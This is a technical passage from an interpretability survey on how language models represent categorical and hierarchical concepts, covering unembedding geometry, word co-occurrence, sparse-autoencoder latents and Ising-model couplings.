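In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score each possible next token. They estimated a vector in Gemma 2B for each of 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. Ideally, every animal word has the same positive dot product with the vector for "animal", and every other word has a dot product of 0. Words held out of the estimate came close to this pattern. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the pattern disappeared.

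According to their theory, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" therefore each consist of the whole "animal" vector plus a part perpendicular to it. The shared "animal" vector adds a positive amount to their dot product, so the total is negative only if the two remaining parts oppose each other strongly enough to outweigh it.

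A small example shows what subtraction does. Suppose the first coordinate stands for "animal" and each sibling has one further coordinate of its own:

- mammal = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- bird = (1, 0, 1, 0)
- fish = (1, 0, 0, 1)

| What is subtracted from each vector | Cosine between any two siblings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| The first coordinate, (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The siblings' average, (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | −0.5 |

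Both subtracted vectors satisfy the theory's condition, since each is perpendicular to the differences between itself and the three siblings. In this example, Park and colleagues' method gives the average if the three groups contain the same number of words and vary equally. Subtracting that average makes the siblings seem to oppose each other, although their original vectors overlap positively and the example doesn't depend on exclusion.

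The same happens with any k vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosines are all equal. Subtracting their average makes every cosine −1/(k − 1), whether it was 0.9 or −0.1 before. Principal component analysis also subtracts the average, so the earlier caution about the circle of months applies to plots of siblings too.

In the unembedding layer, the model's behaviour does not determine the origin from which angles are measured. The softmax function, which turns token scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can change every cosine between the vectors. Park and colleagues use the average unembedding vector across the vocabulary as the origin and rescale the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. The resulting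 angles reasonably describe how words relate to one another, but they differ from the angles that cause interference in a layer's activations.

Park and colleagues also describe a set of exclusive concepts, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a simplex, which generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron. By itself, this description barely constrains the angles, because any three points that are not on one line form a triangle and any four that are not in one plane form a tetrahedron. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the shapes and right angles they report occur almost everywhere, even where the theory doesn't predict them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that one comparison with random vectors was bound to succeed. If r is a random vector in a high-dimensional space, its dot product with the vector for "mammal" is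 close to 0. The dot product of "mammal" minus r with r is therefore close to minus the squared length of r, so it can't be near 0.

### Siblings that occur together in text

The distances between siblings are more informative than the shape they form. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) showed that categories closer together in WordNet have vectors with higher cosine similarity in Gemma. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports a similar result for languages in several models. Within the Germanic and Romance families, more similar languages have closer representations, even though most texts are in only one language.

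Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive this pattern from how often words appear near each other. They found that words a short distance apart in WordNet occur together more often, and that the effect falls off roughly exponentially with distance. For a small hierarchy of organisms, the curve they fitted gives a cosine of e^(−1.235d) between two words that are d steps apart:

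| Pair | Steps apart | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and bird | 1 | 0.29 |
| Bird and fish | 2 | 0.08 |
| Bird and tree | 4 | 0.01 |

All the predicted cosines are positive, but the same model also predicts axes along which siblings have opposite signs. The first principal axis has the same sign for every word, the second separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Bird and fish can therefore have opposite signs on one axis while their full vectors have a small positive cosine. Nava and Wyart confirmed this order of axes in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and found the same pattern in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors.

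In this explanation, the geometry depends on how often words appear in the same passage, not on whether they exclude each other. "Bird" and "fish" can't be the same token, but they often appear in the same passage. The result is strongest for word2vec, where the mathematics applies directly. For Gemma, it shows that co-occurrence could explain the pattern but doesn't rule out other causes.

### Latents that divide a continuum

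Some exclusive latents stand for neighbouring parts of one continuous quantity, such as temperature. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined such quantities in SAEs trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved surface or line:

- A few latents span the space that contains it, and all of them fire for every value.
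- Each latent covers a small region, and latents for different regions rarely fire together.
- Many latents cover overlapping regions, so some fire together and others do not.

In synthetic data with known shapes, the number of active latents determined which of these occurred. The Llama SAEs mostly showed the third. When the quantity was the calendar year, some latents fired for years with a particular last digit, while others depended on the decade. Exclusion between latents can therefore come from how the SAE divides a quantity, even if the language model has no separate features for the parts of that quantity.

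To find latents that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It treats each latent as a switch, with sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a whole pattern of switches is proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs and the second over all latents. The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent fires. Given the state of all the other latents, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be on or off together, and negative if one tends to be off when the other is on.

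With only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula. Let P₁₁ be the probability that both are active, P₀₀ that neither is, and P₁₀ and P₀₁ that only one is. Then

J = ¼ log(P₁₁P₀₀ / (P₁₀P₀₁))

Independent latents have a coupling of 0. Suppose two latents each fire on 1% of tokens and fire together only a tenth as often as chance predicts. Their phi coefficient is −0.009, which looks negligible, but their coupling is −0.58. The coupling is therefore better at showing exclusion between rare latents, though it still needs enough text to distinguish exclusion from chance. If two latents never fire together, their coupling is minus infinity, so a practical fit has to limit its size.

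With more latents, the model also removes indirect links. For example, two latents that respond to different French words may both be active more often in French text. If a third latent indicates French, that latent can account for the link, and the model can give the first two a coupling near zero.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings and the probability that one latent fires given that another does separated the three groups most clearly. Neither decoder cosine nor the correlation between activation strengths recovered the groups. According to the paper, cosine can fail because latents that together span a space may be nearly perpendicular, and because latents for neighbouring regions need not have similar directions. It can also fail when latents are arranged in a circle. Three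 latents 120 degrees apart have cosines of −0.5, so a method that looks for high cosines would separate them.

This seems to conflict with Engels and colleagues, who found the weekdays by clustering latents by cosine similarity, but the two studies ran different tests. Engels and colleagues only had to find some families, and latents packed densely around a circle form a chain of close neighbours that clustering can link together. Bhalla and colleagues tested whether cosine similarity could group three selected latents for each concept, using a different model and different SAEs.

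Nine latents are too few to establish how often decoder cosine fails. The latents within each group are also not strictly exclusive. The probability of firing together was among the measures that worked best, so latents for the same concept must fire together more often than latents for different concepts. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping unreliable when latents respond to several things at once.

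In a related experiment, Peng and colleagues picked twelve month latents from their largest SAE and gave the embedding model all 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31". Principal component analysis of the latents' activations recovered the curved structure of the dates without using the decoder directions. If every date activated exactly one latent with the same strength, the months would all be equally far apart, so the order of the months must come from latents that fire for more than one month.

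### How much shared meaning it takes

In classifiers, the exclusion between categories strongly affects training and can shape how the categories are arranged. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* describes earlier work on neural collapse, in which the final-layer representations of a classifier's categories converge to the corners of a simplex.

 According to the same 2026 paper, later studies found a similar structure in language models by treating next-token prediction as a form of classification.

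If k directions are all equally far apart, their cosine is at least −1/(k − 1). Now add a shared component that makes up a share w of each direction's squared length. The lowest possible cosine becomes

(kw − 1)/(k − 1)

This is positive whenever w is greater than 1/k:

| Members of the family | Lowest equal cosine without a shared component | Shared component that raises it to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 50% |
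| 3 | −0.5 | 33% |
| 7 | −0.17 | 14% |
| 12 | −0.09 | 8% |
| 22 | −0.05 | 5% |

To cancel the effect of exclusion, the shared component has to make up half of each direction in a family of two, but only a twentieth in a family of 22. For typical pairs in large families, shared meaning therefore easily outweighs exclusion. This fits the measured a-prefix cosines and the predicted cosines for organisms, which are positive or close to zero.

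A few pairs within a family could be nearly opposite, such as days three steps apart on the weekday circle, if the component that all the days share is small. But exclusion doesn't favor partners from the same family, because a token that is "Monday" is never "bird" either. A feature for "bird" also has no weekday component to raise its cosine with "Monday". If a network does put "Monday" in an antipodal pair, its partner is therefore more likely to be an unrelated feature than another day of the week.
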